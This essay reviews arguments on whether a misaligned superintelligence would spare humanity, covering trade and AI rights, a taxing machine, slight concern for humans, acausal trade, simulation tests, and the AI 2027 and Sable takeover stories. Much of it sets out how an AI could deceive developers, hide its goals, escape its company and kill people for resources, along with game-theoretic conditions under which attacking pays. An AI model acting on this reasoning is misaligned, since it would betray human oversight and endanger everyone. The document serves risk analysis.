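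This peace is strange because it depends on humans treating the AI rather badly. If they left it alone instead, the AI would get 5,000 by attacking them and only 3,000 by leaving them alone.

It is also fragile, because it depends on how much there is to divide. The AI must get more than 1,000, or it will fight. Humans must get more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone, and the AI would then attack them. Together they need more than 4,000. A total of 5,000 is enough, but Salib and Goldstein show that with 3,999 no division works, even though the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

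The AI would also have little reason to believe the promise. Every improvement in its treatment requires humans to give something up, so they will be tempted to break their word. They will be more tempted if they expect the AI to grow stronger, because they would have a better chance of defeating it now than later. Political scientists call this a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

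### Trade in place of a truce

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages them. Companies already have these rights. A contract not to fight would be useless, because the victim of a breach might have no court left to go to. But courts can enforce small, ordinary contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, which it could use for any goal it liked.

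The contracts would be of little use without the other rights, because people could confiscate whatever the AI earned. Salib and Goldstein give the example of early modern Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it accused. Foreign merchants couldn't recover their loans to merchants it had imprisoned, so they became reluctant to do business in Portugal.

Enforceable contracts solve a small prisoner's dilemma. If a buyer and a seller complete a deal, each gets 3, and if neither does anything, each gets 1. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing. The seller can cheat in the same way, so rational people wouldn't trade. Salib and Goldstein assume that when a court makes a cheat pay compensation, each side gets 2, so both do better by keeping the deal.

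Each round of trade earns a side three units, while a successful attack would bring 5,000. But an attack can happen only once, and trade can go on indefinitely. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade, more than it could have gained by attacking. This holds only if neither side knows which round will be the last. If they knew, they would have nothing to lose by attacking in that round, and each would have a reason to attack a little earlier to get in first.

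Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is about groups of similar ability. Even among such groups, trade doesn't always prevent war. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 although they were among each other's best customers.

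### What the peace depends on

The figure of 1,667 rounds is right only if a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Suppose instead that each side values every round at δ times the one before, where δ is below 1. An endless series of trades is then worth 3 / (1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one round a week, a side would have to value next year's gains at at least about 97 percent of this year's. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting would in general just increase the number of rounds required. That is true only for very patient players, because a less patient one would never reach 5,000 however long it traded. But Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, so the yearly gains could be much larger than in the example.

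A bigger problem is that the gains from trade keep growing in this model while the gains from victory stay at 5,000. An AI that won a war could use what it had captured to build more factories and computers, so its gains would grow too. We need to compare what the AI could produce in partnership with people to what it could produce alone, using everything they had owned. If people contributed little, the gains from trade might never match the gains from victory.

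Even when trade is worth more, fear can prevent it. Let V be the total value of trade to each side and p the chance that the other side attacks. A side that keeps trading gets V(1 − p) on average, and a side that attacks gets 5,000(1 − p) + 1,000p. Trading is better only if

p < (V − 5,000) / (V − 4,000)

If V is 5,001, a side should trade only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below about one in a thousand. That limit rises to 50 percent if V is 6,000 and 83 percent if V is 10,000. Contract rights therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into Schelling's problem, which is easier to solve but still dangerous when trade is only slightly better than war. Salib and Goldstein recognise that mutual trade and mutual attack would both be stable. They expect both sides to choose trade because they think it would be worth far more. They want to grant the rights before AIs become dangerous, partly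 to show that humans intend to cooperate.

All this assumes that neither side can be sure of winning. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. War would then be worth 40 percent of the resources to each side, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each of them more than that. If the AI's chance of winning were 99 percent, war would be worth about 79 percent to it, and it would have no reason to leave humans more than about 21 percent. If it were 99.99 percent sure of winning a war that destroyed only a ten-thousandth of the resources, it would leave them at most about 0.02 percent. People could live on a tiny share of the solar system, but by then they might have no way to make the AI keep the agreement.

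Salib and Goldstein think that rights would make no difference if an AI could defeat humanity with almost no losses and had no use for human help. "We are dead either way," they write. They also admit that rights could help a moderately powerful AI become that strong, since it could spend its earnings on weapons, computers or political influence. Humans would then lose a later war after avoiding an earlier one that they might have won. To reduce this danger, Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs copy themselves freely, improve themselves without human oversight or keep their activities private.

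They also suggest a system that would cripple the world's production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. Losing those chips would probably hurt the AIs much more than people, who do most of their computing on ordinary chips. But an AI planning an attack would have a strong reason to disable the system first.

### Comparative advantage and the horses

For trade to last, people must have something to sell. They may remain better than AIs at some tasks for longer than we expect, since human hands are good at delicate work and training data for some jobs may be hard to find. Salib and Goldstein doubt that this advantage will last forever. They argue that people could still find work after AIs had become better at everything, because of comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains when each party does the work for which it gives up the least. In their example, a lawyer could do her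 own tax return in half an hour, but she would miss $500 of legal work, so she saves money by paying a slower accountant $300.

Yudkowsky works through a fuller example before explaining why he doesn't think trade would save humanity. Two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is faster at making both.

| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
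|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hotdogs in 9 hours, while Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs in 45 hours and no buns. In the time each needs to make one hotdog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania could make 1.5, so both gain by trading two buns for each hotdog.

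The calculation leaves out Sylvania's land. Trade saves Freedonia one hour in 26. If taking over Sylvania's fields would save it three hours, and the conquest took only one hour of work, Freedonia would do better to take the fields than to trade.

Comparative advantage can make a worker's labour worth something, but it doesn't guarantee that the labour is worth enough to keep the worker alive. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses. After cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, and their work was presumably worth buying at some price. But that price was often too low to cover their hay and stabling, and many went to the slaughterhouse. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Yudkowsky's other example is the European settlement of America. Europeans could have traded with the Native Americans and left them their land, but they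 valued the land more than the trade.

Crops waste so much light that feeding one person takes farmland that receives at least 10,000 watts of sunlight on average. Solar panels that are 20 percent efficient would turn that into 2,000 watts of electricity, enough to run about two of the largest AI chips sold in the mid-2020s. If a superintelligence could get two such chips, and they could do more for it than the person could, it would gain by replacing the farm with panels.

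Salib and Goldstein accept this reasoning for an AI that is short of energy, which they say would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". But they think an AI might run short of chips first, and people don't need AI chips to live. An AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers, for example, would lose an hour of searching for every hour a chip spent controlling repair robots. It might therefore hire people to look after its servers and give them electricity or vaccine designs in return. The better it became at finding primes, the more valuable each hour on a chip would be, and the more it would gain by hiring people.

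A chip shortage might keep people employed for a while. But an AI that was short of chips would have a good reason to build more chip factories, which need land and energy. Once it had enough chips to use all the power it could get, energy would be the limit again. People might also have no job even during a shortage, because a repair robot might run on an old chip that was no good for finding primes.

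Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI could end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. That would help only up to a point, because the reactors' waste heat would eventually make the Earth too hot for people to live on.

### A superintelligence that taxes

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) argues that people might survive even if a superintelligence were far stronger than they were and gave no weight to their welfare. Thompson imagines a machine that needs zinc to make paperclips and can either buy it from the people who own it or steal it.

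In the simplest case, a government can still punish the machine. The machine gains more from theft than from trade unless it is punished, which would leave it worse off than if it had traded. The threat of punishment works only if carrying it out would harm people less than the theft did. A machine could therefore commit thefts too small to be worth punishing, and enough of them could add up to a large loss.

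Thompson then makes the machine too strong to punish but gives it rivals that are just as strong. People can flee to the territory of a rival that steals less. If the local machine takes everything, some of them leave, and it gets less in every later period. It can also "skim", which means taking a moderate amount and leaving enough for people to stay. Let S be the value of taking everything, T the value of skimming, and L the value of what the machine can take in each period after people flee. Thompson assumes that S is the largest and L the smallest. If δ is again the value of each period relative to the one before, the machine does better to skim when

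T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δL / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − L)

If S is 100, T is 60 and L is 20, the machine skims as long as it values the next period at least half as much as this one.

People might have nowhere to go, because one superintelligence dominates the others or because several collude. Thompson thinks they could still avoid the worst. If the machine took everything, people would have less reason, and perhaps less ability, to produce zinc. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a dictator with a secure hold on a country has an "encompassing interest" in its prosperity, because a richer country produces more to tax. Thompson applies the same logic to a superintelligence. The inequality is the same, except that T is now a tax and L is what the machine can take from people who have stopped producing much. A patient machine would become a "rational autocrat", and it might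 limit its own powers so that people would invest more.

Life under such an autocrat could still be very bad. Thompson treats slavery as a version of the same case. A patient owner would give its slaves healthcare and education if that increased what it could take from them, and would have no reason to torture them if torture reduced their output.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because a program with backups has no natural lifespan. Some researchers hope to make AIs safer by giving them only short-term goals, so that they have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted machine that did gain power would have less reason to leave people anything. Rivals could also make a machine impatient. If it expects one to overthrow it next year, it should take what it can now. Rivals give people somewhere to flee, but they could therefore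 also make each machine more predatory.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the machine gets only one opportunity to take anything. People protect themselves by producing only enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. The machine can then ignore them or pay in advance for zinc that they haven't made yet. Let E be the value of the zinc on delivery and I the value of ignoring people and doing something else. The machine pays in advance if

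β ≥ I / E

where β is how much it values something later compared with the same thing now. If E is 50 and I is 40, it pays as long as β is at least 0.8. The idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on west central Africa before colonial rule, where people protected themselves from bandits by trading with them on credit.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't impose credible punishments, they can't flee, and the machine is short-sighted.

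This is too optimistic, because his argument also depends on L being smaller than T. In other words, the machine must get less from the territory after robbing people than it would by taxing them. Suppose that it can work the mines with robots once people are gone, and that L is 70 instead of 20. The condition for taxing people becomes

δ ≥ (100 − 60) / (100 − 70) = 1.33

which is impossible, because δ is always below 1. Patience now makes things worse, since a patient machine cares more about the extra zinc that it would get in later periods. This is the horse argument again. Thompson's defence is comparative advantage: a superintelligence might have better uses for its processing power than making zinc. But, as with the horses, human labour would also have to be worth more than the land and energy that people use.

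The case with payment in advance has a similar weakness. Thompson assumes that robbing people who produce only enough to live on is worth less than ignoring them, because they have so little. But these people would still be living on land that the machine could use.

He also considers a machine that needs nothing from people but harms them by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find the money. But a machine that needs nothing from people would be very hard to bribe, because they would have to offer something it wants.

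### Too useful to remove?

In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, the biophysicist Stock (2026) argues that an AI would have little reason to get rid of people because they already work for it. He imagines a "not-so-bright" AI deciding how to use humanity. It would have people build power stations and chip factories, mine rare earths, carry devices that record what they say, and connect it to their weapons, all while believing that it serves them. Stock points out that people already do these things, and that countries compete to do them faster.

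This is good evidence that AIs need people now. But the argument weakens as robots improve, and people are building those robots.

Stock doesn't expect AI to destroy humanity, but he describes how a superintelligence could do it if it ever tired of people. It would wait a hundred years, a short time for something that could last much longer, while people connected it to everything they did and trained robots to do all the work they do now. Then it would switch itself off without warning, and the world would go dark. It wouldn't need to fight, because people would depend on it for almost everything.

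A century like that could consist entirely of the voluntary deals that Salib and Goldstein recommend. If a person sold an AI a lesson in repairing servers, both would be better off, but people would have one less skill to sell afterwards. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could forbid AIs from getting better at some of the tasks that people still do best. They admit that people would then lose some of the benefits of trading with more capable machines.

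## Would a very small concern for humans be enough to spare them?

Trade protects people only while a machine has something to gain from them. A machine with nothing to gain might still care about people slightly, and sparing them could take so little of its resources that slight concern would be enough.

### A hundred dollars a year

The argument is mainly Christiano's. In 2023, in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimated that killing people would gain a machine only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. If so, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide whether it killed them. He pointed out that most human societies would spend more than a trillionth of their resources on things like treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He put a trillionth of humanity's resources at $100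 a year.

That figure is about right. The world's economic output in 2023 was roughly $105 trillion, so a trillionth of it was $105, or about a millionth of a cent per person. A billionth, the other end of Christiano's range, was $105,000.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a similar estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the machines' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) reports a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. A month's delay would put one part in 60 billion out of reach, which is within Christiano's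 range.

Whether a small concern is enough also depends on whether it grows with the machine's resources. A reader of Greenblatt's post imagined a machine that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. For this machine, killing 8 billion people would be as bad as losing 8 million stars. It would give up the solar system to spare them, and the reader thought it might slow its expansion too. But if a galaxy has 100 billion stars and delay loses three galaxies a year, the machine would lose about 570,000 stars a minute, so it would wait at most 14 minutes to spare humanity. A machine that set aside a fixed share of everything for people could justify waiting a month even if the share were only a billionth.

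If sparing people takes almost no resources, even a slight preference for a world without them is enough for machines to kill them. Christiano accepts this, and mentions machines that don't like humans very much or that want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Greenblatt thinks machines are unlikely to actively want to kill people, but can't rule it out because humans feature so heavily in AI training. We therefore need some reason to expect that machines would care about people rather than dislike them.

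### Preferences left over from training

A superintelligent machine might have some concern for people because of its training, even if that training failed to make it safe. Current language models learn from human writing, which is full of people caring about each other, and then from human ratings that reward them for being considerate.

Christiano also argues from the example of humans, who give much more than a millionth of their resources to the interests of creatures too weak to demand anything, even though they evolved without anyone trying to make them kind. He expects a machine's preferences to be messy, like ours, and a mind with many different preferences is more likely to include a little kindness. Training would also put almost no pressure on a machine to lose that kindness, since spending a trillionth of its resources on it would hardly affect how well the machine did.

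Soares replies in *Niceness is unnatural* that human kindness depends on many details of how humans developed. Evolution selected for having more descendants, and kindness only tended to go along with that. A mind could acquire a goal like that in many other ways. A very different mind would fill in the details differently, and Soares thinks the result would probably be far from anything we would recognise as niceness. Yudkowsky has listed about ten such details, including our ancestors' need to trade favours and their habit of understanding others by empathy.

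Christiano thinks the list supports his view. If ten separate accidents all made humans kinder, kindness seems easy to produce by accident, and accidents will shape machines too. Nobody has shown that the accidents that shaped humans were unusually favourable.

Soares's stronger objection, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, is that making a machine care about humans even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and thinks over its values, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. A machine that likes grateful humans has to help real ones while it is weak, but a superintelligence could make something easier to please. A reader of Greenblatt's post thought the most likely result of partly successful alignment was a crowd of crude simulated humans who said "amazing work" all day.

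Even a machine with real concern for people might alter them. Soares expects that humans trying to preserve nature might change it deeply, for example to stop wild animals from suffering. A machine that treated humanity the same way would end up with what he calls a facsimile of it. He said he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could instead turn them into creatures that understood friendship.

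Christiano answered that most people don't help others this way. They would try something else if the creatures they were helping hated the plan. Soares thought the danger was subtler, because people might agree to every step and still end up as something they would never have chosen to become. After the exchange, Soares took somewhat more seriously the possibility that a misaligned machine would warp existing humans in some direction it preferred instead of killing them.

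Another reader of Soares's post suggested that machines trained on human culture might avoid this problem by learning to respect the boundaries of other beings, without being fond of humans in particular. Such a machine would never create humans if there were none, but it would respect the boundaries of those it found. It would have no use for a facsimile, because it wouldn't be trying to produce anything.

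*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024), a forum post, described the debate as unresolved and tried to restart it. Christiano makes a good case that we can't be confident a machine would have no preferences involving humans. But even if it had some, keeping people alive might not be the best way to satisfy them.

### Would a curious machine keep us?

Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, has argued that a machine that wants to understand the universe would spare humans because they make the universe more interesting.

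Musk compares keeping humans with having nothing in their place, but the machine would compare it with whatever else it could do with the same land and energy. Still, humans would need so little, about a billionth of the machine's resources, that they would have to be only slightly interesting to be worth keeping. They are also the only civilisation the machine would know of, and it couldn't undo their extinction. A curious machine would therefore have good reason to keep them at least until it had learned what it could from them.

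After that, it might lose interest, as Schmidhuber expects, or it could keep detailed records and a few samples instead of a living population. Curiosity is also a reason to experiment on people, even in ways they would dislike.

A machine may not be curious in this way. According to *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, curiosity is an emotion that serves a useful function in humans, and AIs could fulfill that function differently. A machine could learn a great deal about the universe without finding any of it interesting, by estimating how much each experiment would help with its goals and running those worth the time and resources.

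### Payment from aliens

A machine that doesn't care about humans may expect that, if it spreads far enough, it could meet aliens who do care and would pay for them. Soares finds it plausible that a machine would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, who might put the humans in a zoo. Another reader asked why aliens would want a human zoo more than the machine itself would. There may be many alien civilisations, so even if most have no interest in humans, one of them might.

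Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, they would already have taken the Earth. Even if the machine and the aliens both travelled at almost the speed of light, they wouldn't meet for about 50 million years.

Records would take far fewer resources to keep for that long than living people. Suppose a full brain scan takes up a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, which is only a guess. Researchers have stored data in DNA at about 200 petabytes per gram. At that density, the DNA holding scans of all 8 billion people would weigh 40 tonnes. So the prospect of a sale is a reason to scan people before they die, but a weak reason to keep them alive.

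The aliens would also need to want humans in particular. A reader of Greenblatt's post argued that ordinary kindness wouldn't be enough, because kind aliens might prefer to use the same resources for a trillion happy beings of some other sort.

### Acausal trade

Some writers think that a machine could spare humans in return for something it values, provided by parties in places it will never reach. This would be acausal trade, which is cooperation between parties who can't communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. For example, two people who know that they reason in exactly the same way can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because each knows that the other will make the same choice.

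The partners in this case would be civilisations that solved alignment. They might live in distant parts of a very large universe or, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, in other branches of our own history. Such a civilisation would make some paperclips for a paperclip-making machine elsewhere if it predicted that the machine would spare the humans there. The deal could appeal only to a machine that cared about paperclips it would never see.

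Let p be the share of civilisations that solve alignment, and assume that machines take over all the rest. Let c be the share of its resources that a machine gives up by sparing people, and s the share that each successful civilisation pays. If all of them control similar amounts, machines gain from the deal when

ps > (1 − p)c

If c is a billionth and 10 percent of civilisations succeed, each successful one has to give up a little over nine billionths of what it owns. The share rises to a thousandth if only one in a million succeeds, and to everything if only one in a billion does.

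Soares suspects that p is extremely small for worlds like ours. Matolcsi quotes a comment Soares left on an earlier post of his own, which points out that someone can give humanity a 20 percent chance without thinking that 20 percent of the branches starting from today will succeed. The outcome may already be practically settled, even though we don't know which way. If success needed 75 quantum coin tosses to land the right way, only one branch in 4 × 10²² would survive. Everything the survivors had would hardly be enough to buy the other branches a single star.

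Matolcsi sees no reason to count only the branches that split off today. Civilisations that split off 200 years ago, or that merely resemble ours, could contribute as well. Soares replied that more distant relatives would have far more doomed populations to rescue and no special reason to choose us. But if the formula is right, the number of doomed populations matters only relative to the number of successes.

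Soares also argued that the rescuers would waste resources on civilisations that had never existed, because they couldn't tell which ones had really died. He conceded that this argument was wrong while he and Matolcsi were negotiating the terms of a bet. He still thought that alien buyers were a better way to picture the idea, and that whatever they did with us was more likely to be weird than nice.

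The successful civilisations would also have to hand over the promised planets after the danger to themselves had passed. Matolcsi worries that his future self will decide the planets are better used for something else, so he wants to commit himself now. One reader compared this to a child vowing to spend all his money on comic books and action figures when he grows up. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honour such a vow if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his money.

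None of this makes machines cooperative in general. Some people hope they will be, because certain theories of rational choice recommend cooperating with anyone who can predict what you will do. Soares replies that a paperclip-maker following such a theory cooperates only when that gets it more paperclips.

He considers developers who have a machine locked in a box and offer to release it in return for half the universe. The machine has a reason to keep the deal only if the developers can tell beforehand whether it will, and would keep it locked up if it wouldn't. Suppose they look at code they only partly understand, guess that there is a 50 percent chance it will keep the deal, and release it on those odds. A machine that intends to cheat then gets out just as easily as an honest one, and keeps the whole universe instead of half. To detect the cheat, developers would need to understand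 its mind so well that they could probably build a machine that wanted to help them anyway.

### Could the machine be in a test?

Matolcsi's own proposal depends on the machine being unsure whether its world is real. The idea goes back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and Bostrom mentions it in *Superintelligence*.

Matolcsi proposes that if humans solve alignment and spread through space, they should run many simulations of societies that are about to build superintelligence, realistic enough to fool a young AI. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators watch what it does. To pass, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, and then alter itself so that it will leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. An AI that passes gets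 ten planets in the real universe, and one that fails gets, at best, a computer to live on.

An AI that takes over the real world would have to consider that it might be in one of these tests. Let q be the chance that it is. If it spares people, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it isn't, so a paperclip-maker should spare them when

10q > 1 − q

This is true if q is more than 1/11, or about 9 percent. After altering itself, the AI can conquer the universe and may become sure that its world is real, but it can no longer reverse its decision.

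The AI would give up more by sparing people if doing so also delayed it. Matolcsi estimates that it would lose at most a hundred-millionth of its resources from a year's delay, even if it were racing aliens for territory. He thinks so many people would want to save their families that they could raise ten times that share for rewards.

Soares objects that the number of simulations should not matter. An AI that cares about the total number of paperclips should treat a million simulations with a reward of ten planets each the same as one simulation with a reward of ten million planets. Matolcsi agrees, and says that the proposal is then just acausal trade. He would still run many simulations because the first AI to take over might not reason so carefully, and might be swayed more by the thought that most minds in its position are being tested.

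The AI might also think of other possible simulators. Soares asks why they would reward it for being kind to humans and not, say, for pursuing its own goals well. Another reader suggested that a victorious AI could run simulations of its own, to reassure its younger self that it was safe to ignore people. Matolcsi thinks humans would outbid such an AI, because many of them would give far more than one planet to save the Earth, while an AI that wanted only paperclips would not give more than one to have it destroyed.

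Matolcsi admits his plan could fail in other ways. An AI might refuse to give up a planet it could see for a reward from beings it had never met. It might want something so cruel that no decent simulator could offer it. Or it might decide that killing a lot of people was the surest way to take over. He would reduce the reward for each person killed, but such an AI would accept a smaller reward for a better chance of winning.

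This last problem also limits all the other sources of concern. While a machine is barely ahead of people, killing them might improve its chance of winning by a few percent, and a concern for them worth a billionth of its resources couldn't outweigh that gain.

### When a little concern is not enough

The danger would continue after a takeover. Greenblatt lists several situations in which slight concern for humans would not protect them from the industrial growth that follows.

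The machine might be impatient. Greenblatt gives the case of a machine that would lose more than one part in a million of what it values if it were delayed by a month. A machine would reach that figure even if it valued everything only about a thousandth of a percent less for each year it had to wait. At 1 percent per year, the loss from a month's delay would be about one part in 1,200, which is more than 800,000 times a billionth. Greenblatt adds that impatient machines are less likely to take over in the first place, because a takeover would be worth less to them and they would be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

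Several machines might be racing each other. If each one's industry doubles every year, a machine that pauses for a month ends up about 6 percent smaller than a rival that doesn't, and it could lose much more if the rival then attacked it. They could all pause together and lose almost nothing, but only if they trusted each other to do so. Greenblatt notes that machines with no wish to expand wouldn't prevent the race unless they reached an agreement with the expanding machines or fought them.

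A machine that cared slightly about humans might also never act on that concern. Humans and their organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, partly because deciding what to do and arranging it takes more effort than the goal is worth to them. Greenblatt thinks machines running a vast industrial expansion would probably be better at this than we are. But keeping billions of people alive is complicated, and a machine that cared about them only slightly might not do it carefully.

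### What would survival be like?

The cost also depends on what the machine is trying to save.

| Kind of survival | What people would have | Share of the machine's eventual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Intact Earth | A planet without catastrophic environmental damage | Probably less than a billionth |
| Shelter | Their bodies, in artificial surroundings, while industry ruins the planet outside | Less than for an intact Earth |
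| Upload | Their minds, running on a computer | Perhaps a trillionth or less |
| Zoo | Whatever their keeper chose to provide | Depends on the keeper |

The figures for the Earth and for uploads are Greenblatt's. He ranks shelters but gives no figure for them, and he offers no estimate for a zoo. A machine that cared just enough about humans to upload them might scan everyone's brain and let the oceans boil.

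People disagree about whether you survive if your body is killed but your mind is copied. Greenblatt treats an upload as a death unless the person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection. Matolcsi would give a simulated AI ten planets for leaving people alone. The AI would get only two if it killed their bodies and ran their minds on a computer, and only if the copies had experiences like those of the originals. Soares says that if machines burn your body, you have died, even if aliens later wake up a copy.

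One reader of Soares's post objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If humans were likely to keep a small corner of the universe, the reader argued, it would be misleading to tell the public that everyone would almost certainly die. Soares replied that he expected death in the ordinary sense. He also said he hadn't thought much about whether people might end up on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, because that question mattered far less to him than losing the rest of the universe.

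## How do the detailed extinction stories go, and could they happen?

Writers usually argue separately for each motive a machine might have for killing people. Two works from 2025 combine several of these motives in a story that runs from the first dangerous machine to the last human death. Writing such a story requires an author to decide what the machine needs at each stage and why it doesn't act sooner, which makes the weak steps easier to find.

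### The race ending of AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of the scenario's two endings, an American company slows down and humans stay in control. In the other, the "race" ending, everyone dies. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them.

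The fictional company OpenBrain is a few months ahead of its Chinese rival. By late 2027 it has 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 doing research at 60 times human speed. OpenBrain's staff discover that the system has lied to them about research that could expose its real goals. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using it.

Training has left Agent-4 with a jumble of drives rather than a single goal. These include drives to learn, to grow and to produce impressive research, and Agent-4 can't tell which of them it would endorse on reflection. So, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, it designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4 by gathering power and resources and removing threats, and leaves the details for later.

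By December 2027, Agent-5 could perhaps seize power openly, but people could probably still switch it off. It fears reprisal, so it is patient and doesn't kill anyone. Instead, it gives excellent advice, trades favours and makes itself indispensable to officials.

In 2028, the American and Chinese AIs each warn their own government about the other side's weapons. Both countries set up special economic zones where an AI plans everything and workers build factories by following its instructions on phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month. In 2029, the two AIs arrange a peace treaty that replaces them both with a joint successor called Consensus-1. It serves the two AIs, which have avoided a war with each other and now have no rival, though people believe it will serve everyone.

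The machines could probably first do without people some time in 2029, though the story gives no date. By the end of that year only a few human industries still make anything that the robots will buy, and everyone knows that the machines would win a war. Consensus-1 still waits, because gathering more power would make its victory more certain. Meanwhile most diseases have cures and poverty has ended, so most people conclude that someone has solved alignment.

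By early 2030 the factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months Consensus-1 builds around the places where people live, then decides that the people are too much in the way. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors. By 2035 the machines have put trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the Sun and covered the Earth with data centres, laboratories and particle colliders. They keep brain scans of the dead, and they have bred human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything, because this satisfies some of the drives Agent-4 got from its training.

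The machines kill people deliberately, because people are in the way of their use of land. Fear of reprisal can't explain the killing, since people can no longer retaliate. The motive is the same as in by-product extinction, where the machines let pollution kill people instead of doing it on purpose.

This is also the least supported step in the story. Leaving people alone would take so few of the machines' resources that, as Christiano argued, even a faint concern for people would have been enough to spare them. Consensus-1 does have some preferences that involve humans, but scans and obedient creatures satisfy them with fewer resources than real people would. Soares feared this outcome when he wrote about facsimiles of humanity. Training could produce it, but a slightly different mix of drives would have led the machines to leave people a reserve.

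The forecast dates have already changed. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to match humans across the board, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* describes an update that put superintelligence in 2034 and gave no date for the end of humanity. The authors have since revised their forecasts again. A delay would give people longer to catch a system like Agent-4, but it wouldn't change the order of events.

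### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell the other story in Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It illustrates their general claim, which Soares states in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, that if anyone builds AI smarter than humans with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will most likely die.

A company called Galvanic has a new AI, Sable, that thinks better the more chips it runs on and doesn't reason in any human language. One night Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips to see whether it can solve some famous mathematical problems. Sable's training has given it strange preferences that nobody intended. Sable works out that it could satisfy them better with more resources and without Galvanic in charge, and it hides this conclusion. Later it copies itself to computers outside the company, gets money, and finds people to work for it, many of whom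 don't know what they are working for.

At this point Sable can't kill everyone, because it still needs people to run power stations and chip factories. It releases an engineered disease that gives people cancer. Many die, and the survivors hand over more and more computing power so that AI can design treatments. Robots take the jobs of the dead. Sable eventually makes itself far more intelligent, develops molecular-scale manufacturing, and no longer needs anyone. It turns the Earth and the other planets into factories, power plants and computers, and sends probes to other stars, where they may one day kill alien life.

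The final deaths are a pure case of by-product extinction. The disease is harder to classify, because Sable releases it to make the survivors depend on machines, not out of fear of punishment or to clear land. Its motive is resources, in this case a human economy it can control.

That plan looks very risky for Sable. A disease that killed too many engineers would damage the industry Sable was trying to take over, and Sable would have to predict how billions of frightened people would react. Agent-5 makes itself so useful that governments build the robots willingly, which gets the same result with much less danger of an accident. Sable's story also depends on a sudden jump in ability during one night. If machines improve more gradually, developers might see weaker systems try the same things first and fail.

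### RAND tries to work out how it could be done

Neither story shows that the killing would work. In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical about the danger. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong.

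Extinction would require killing nearly everyone. Vermeer thinks that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 830,000.

The team examined three threats that people already worry about.

| Threat | Could an AI use it to kill everyone? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter |
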